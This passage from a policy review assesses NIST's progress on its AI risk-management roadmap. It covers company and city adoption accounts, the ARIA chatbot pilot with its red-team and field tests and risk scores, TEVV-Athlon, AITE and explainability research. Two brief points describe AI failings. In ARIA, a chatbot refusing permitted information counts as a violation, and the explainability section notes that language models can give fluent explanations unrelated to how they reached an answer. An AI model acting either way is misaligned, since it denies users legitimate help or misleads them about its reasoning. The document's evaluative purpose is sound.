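Workday's entry is a two-page account of how it adopted the framework, which Workday describes as NIST's first case study of industry adoption. The company first matched the AI RMF to its existing internal controls and looked for areas to refine. Staff from several departments then wrote new guidelines for responsible AI and changed how the company rates product risk. Workday also set up an advisory board of senior executives, separated the reporting lines of developers from those of the people who oversee them, and wrote a questionnaire for AI tools it buys.

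This would help another company decide where to start, and others could also copy the separation of reporting lines. But Workday gives no staff numbers, costs or timetable, and doesn't name the areas that needed refining. Under "Results & Impact", it lists new committees and documents. It doesn't say whether errors, complaints or biased outcomes changed, so a reader can't tell whether its products became safer.

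Workday had reasons to leave such things out. It says it uses the AI RMF partly to show customers how rigorous its governance is, and a list of failures would not serve that purpose. NIST notes in the document that it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach. Fully meeting NIST's request in the roadmap would probably require an outside evaluator, or at least a standard form with spaces for cost, time and results.

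A public body may find it easier to be candid. The city of San José in California assessed itself against all 72 of the framework's subcategories, according to RSI Security, a security and compliance firm. Staff from different departments discussed each one in relation to the city's actual uses of AI, without a formal worksheet. They found that the city had a good understanding of which AI systems it had, but needed to improve its governance, accountability and measurement of risk. Those findings are more useful to another city than a list of new committees. However, the assessment measured how closely San José follows the framework, not whether following it prevents harm.

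## What came of the plans for testing and further guidance?

NIST has started more new work on testing than on any other part of the roadmap. It promised under the TEVV item to help develop tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standardised methods, including "from a socio-technical lens", which means studying a system's users and the setting they use it in as well as the software. NIST has since run a pilot with human testers, opened a testbed and drafted several guides. Much of what it offers under the items on guidance, effectiveness and education dates from early 2023 or before.

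### ARIA: testing chatbots with people

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) on 28 May 2024. NIST lists it among its responses to Executive Order 14110, which also set the deadline for the Generative AI Profile. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) expanded the subject of study from the model alone to the model and its users together.

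Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application was a chatbot that took on one or more of three harmless tasks. In the report's appendices, NIST (2025) explains which serious risk each task stands in for:

- **TV Spoilers:** The chatbot discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
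- **Meal Planner:** The chatbot suggests food that fits a person's diet. Mistakes stand in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** The chatbot helps plan a trip. Invented landmarks or routes stand in for false information that a model states confidently.

NIST tested the chatbots in three ways. In model testing, it sent them 16 fixed prompts, such as a request for a Fourth of July barbecue suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbots fail, for example by getting driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the chatbots for their own ordinary requests and then answered questions, including how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

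The harmless tasks let NIST test for failures without exposing anyone to real danger. But they rest on the assumption that if a chatbot doesn't reveal the end of *Friends*, it also wouldn't reveal a medical record, which would need to be tested separately.

Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations. Among other things, they assessed whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it may tell the user and what it must withhold. Both revealing a spoiler and refusing to give permitted information counted as violations. Annotators reached this question 741 times, answering yes 185 times and no 445 times. In the other 111 cases (15%), they could not tell. NIST also reports a smaller set of "calibrated" judgements, with 49 yes and 218 no. Neither set measures how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the conversations include red teaming, in which people tried to cause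 violations.

NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It runs up to 10, and a higher score means more risk. The report gives three examples:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
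| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores above it. Application B best supports including people in the tests, since the fixed prompts alone would have given it 2.29 and ordinary users raised that to 4.29. Application C is more awkward for a programme about realistic use because its overall score comes entirely from eight scripted prompts, while its field test went fairly well.

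The field testers and the annotators also disagreed. For the meal planner, testers' answers came to 2.03, while annotators' judgements of the same kind of session came to 3.56. The gap isn't a clean measure of misplaced trust, because the two groups answered different questions. It is still a reason to collect both testers' answers and annotators' judgements, since a user may not notice that a recipe contains gluten.

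These scores cover only validity and reliability. The plan was to cover ten dimensions, including all seven of the AI RMF's trustworthiness characteristics, according to Fenwick's *NIST Releases Overview of Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The example scores also have no margins of error, which NIST lists as future work, so nobody can say whether 2.80 and 3.39 really differ. The field testers chose their own requests, but they did so in a test session that NIST had set up, and the pilot did not observe what they cooked at home afterward.

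NIST intends ARIA partly to inform later standards and practices. It "is not a certification program", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026, which should help others run their own.

### TEVV-Athlon: a method for designing tests

On 7 August 2026 NIST published a draft for organisations that want to test any kind of AI system, from statistical models to agents. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered NIST AI 200-2, it sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the stages. A hospital with a tool that summarises patient records might go through them like this:

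1. **Articulate and organize.** The hospital decides what it needs to know, such as whether the tool misstates medication often enough to endanger patients.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure and builds the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for its decision and what they leave open.

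The method's product is itself called a TEVV-Athlon. In NIST's terms, the organisation tests its system through Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, an Event might be a morning in which doctors work from the tool's summaries, and a Tool might be a form for recording mistakes. One Block might hold data on how accurate the summaries are, and another on how often doctors catch the errors. In the draft, NIST also builds its own example and gives practical advice on running an assessment.

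NIST does not set tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this a strength. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once people make it a target. A supplier that tunes its product to a well-known benchmark can raise the score without making the product better at the hospital's work. For any evaluation, Marks would ask what it was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose those measurements, what limited the results and what went untested.

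Because the approach is so flexible, two hospitals could test the same product with different Events and get results that can't be compared. A supplier could also design an assessment around its product's strengths and still follow all four stages. A small clinic may not have anyone who can design a sound test. The roadmap promised standardised methods of evaluation, but NIST has drafted a standard process for organisations to design their own. That may be the most anyone can do across so many kinds of AI, but it is less than the roadmap's wording suggests.

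NIST's planned formal standard on TEVV would also help people design suitable tests without prescribing any. In its outline for the standard, NIST explains that methods are changing too fast for detailed technical rules. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline to July 2025.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, is closer to an ordinary benchmark. Outside organisations can supply a dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. A common problem with public benchmarks is that developers may have trained a model on the questions, deliberately or not. NIST addresses this by keeping the test data private. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, in each of which the model receives text and images and answers in text.

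| Subject | Trials | How NIST scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes most |
| Variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms |

At launch, AITE had results from one model. NIST's road map (2026) describes four phases of growth towards hundreds of tests, with a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty in its scores. The timing depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

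AITE is a testbed with benchmarks, so it meets that part of the plan on a small scale. It has no socio-technical tests. The public safety test measures whether a model recognises an event in an image, but a dispatcher who gets too many false alarms may start ignoring them, and only a test that includes dispatchers would show this.

Other NIST work supports testing more generally. In July 2024 NIST released Dioptra, free software that helps developers measure how much certain attacks degrade a system. In early 2026 it took comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". ExecutiveGov reports that a separate publication covers statistical models that can estimate the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely. On 24 November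 2026 NIST issued a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### Does using the framework reduce harm?

All of this work tests AI systems, whereas the roadmap's item on effectiveness is about whether the AI RMF itself helps. In undated slides introducing the framework, NIST listed an evaluation of its effectiveness among the next steps. The published accounts from Workday and San José don't show whether the framework reduces harm, because neither organisation measured harm before and after adopting it.

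Lane's January 2026 report for NIST covers AI standards, not the AI RMF, and it proposes an approach without carrying it out. Much of it still applies to the framework. Lane recommends starting with a feasibility study, measuring before and after the change, and finding a comparison group that the change did not affect.

Each of those steps is difficult for a voluntary framework. Organisations don't have to tell NIST that they use the AI RMF, so there is no list of users to compare with non-users. "Using" it can also mean different things, since one company may work through all 72 subcategories and another may pick five. The organisations that choose to adopt it were probably more careful to begin with, so they might have had fewer accidents than others even without it.

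Counting the harm is harder still, because people who follow the framework look for problems and so will find more of them. Suppose a hospital knows of five wrong summaries a month. It adopts the AI RMF, starts checking summaries against the original records and finds fifty. Its recorded errors have risen tenfold, even though the tool is no worse than before. If the hospital also switches to a newer model that year, a later fall in errors could come from the model rather than the framework.

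Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. Lane cites a federal task force on AI research resources that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a programme costing $2.6 billion over six years, or a little over 1% of the total. The AI RMF is free and public, so NIST can't withhold it from half the country's hospitals. But NIST could invite hospitals to ask for help applying it, give that help to a random half of those that ask, and pay outsiders to count errors in the same way at every hospital that asked. This would measure the effect of the help as much as of the document, but it would avoid comparing careful hospitals with careless ones.

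Even low take-up would need explaining. Lane points out that organisations may ignore a standard because they have never heard of it or because it doesn't suit their needs. Publicity would fix only the first problem.

### Human-AI teaming

NIST said it intended to investigate how to combine people and AI systems to reduce harm. It covers the subject in the AI RMF mainly in Appendix C, which came out on the same day as the roadmap and so can't be a result of it. There NIST calls for clearly defined human roles and notes that a person and an AI system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone. They can also do better together if whoever sets up the team accounts for their different strengths.

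NIST's later *AI Use Taxonomy* (2024), by Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, sorts what people use AI for into 16 activities, such as detection and decision making, which gives researchers a common vocabulary. The Generative AI Profile covers misplaced trust, and field testers in ARIA answered questionnaires about whether they trusted the chatbot and could rely on it.

But ARIA paired one person with one chatbot for a single session. A radiologist might instead check software's findings on a hundred scans a day, and her attention may slip after a long run of correct ones. Her hospital needs to know how many scans she can check properly, whether she should reach her own conclusion before seeing the software's finding, and how often a good overseer would overrule the software. Neither Appendix C nor the ARIA pilot answers these questions.

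### Explainability

NIST's main reports on explainability predate the roadmap. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips and colleagues proposed that a system should give reasons for its output, that the recipients should understand them, and that the reasons should reflect how the system reached its result. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. In another 2021 NIST report, Broniatowski distinguished an explanation of how a model works from an interpretation of what its output means to the user. The AI RMF makes much the same distinction.

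In the roadmap, NIST wanted to connect this research to risk management, which in practice means working out how much explanation a given level of risk calls for. Software that books appointments may need none, while a doctor might reasonably refuse to act on an AI reading of an X-ray without one. The Playbook's 2023 suggestions for Measure 2.9 don't rank methods of explanation by the stakes involved. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed explainability among the subjects still needing basic research, which may be why guidance has lagged. Generative AI has made the problem harder, because a language model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it produced its answer.

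### Tradeoffs and risk tolerances

Both items are difficult because NIST can measure things but is reluctant to say how much of one is worth giving up for another. It has covered at least one tradeoff in detail, in its guidelines on differential privacy, finalised in March 2025. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. A smaller value of a setting called epsilon gives more privacy but usually less accuracy. NIST also discusses tradeoffs briefly in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, first published in January 2024. It says that systems built for accuracy alone tend to do worse on fairness and on resisting attacks, and it leaves organisations to set their own priorities.

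Neither document would much help a hospital choose between a more accurate model and one that its doctors can interpret. ARIA's pilot scored only validity and reliability, so it couldn't show a tradeoff, but ARIA might eventually supply better evidence if NIST scores the same application on several characteristics.

On risk tolerances, the Playbook's *Measure* chapter tells organisations to "define acceptable limits for system performance" without giving a procedure for finding those limits. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after it has revised the AI RMF. Later rounds of ARIA are supposed to let agencies and industries adjust scores to their own risk tolerances, according to GovCIO Media & Research. That would help an organisation apply a tolerance it had already set.

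A method for setting a risk tolerance could be simple. A hospital that uses software to detect fractures could start with how many its radiologists miss without the software, estimate how much each miss harms the patient, and decide with doctors and patients whether to accept the same rate or insist on a lower one. It would also have to decide whether new kinds of mistake count for more than familiar ones. NIST could publish worked examples like this and still let each organization set its own tolerance.

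### Tutorials

The roadmap's last item called for tutorials and other educational resources for different audiences. NIST opened its online AI Resource Center on 30 March 2023. The site's menu links to the AI RMF, the Playbook, the roadmap, use cases, crosswalks, a glossary, a section on measurement and a list of technical reports, but has no entry for tutorials. NIST has a short explainer video, but released it with the framework in January 2023.

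The Playbook and the glossary are useful to readers who already know what they are looking for. A clinic manager with one afternoon to learn the basics would need a shorter guide, written for clinics, that starts with the two or three subcategories most likely to matter there.
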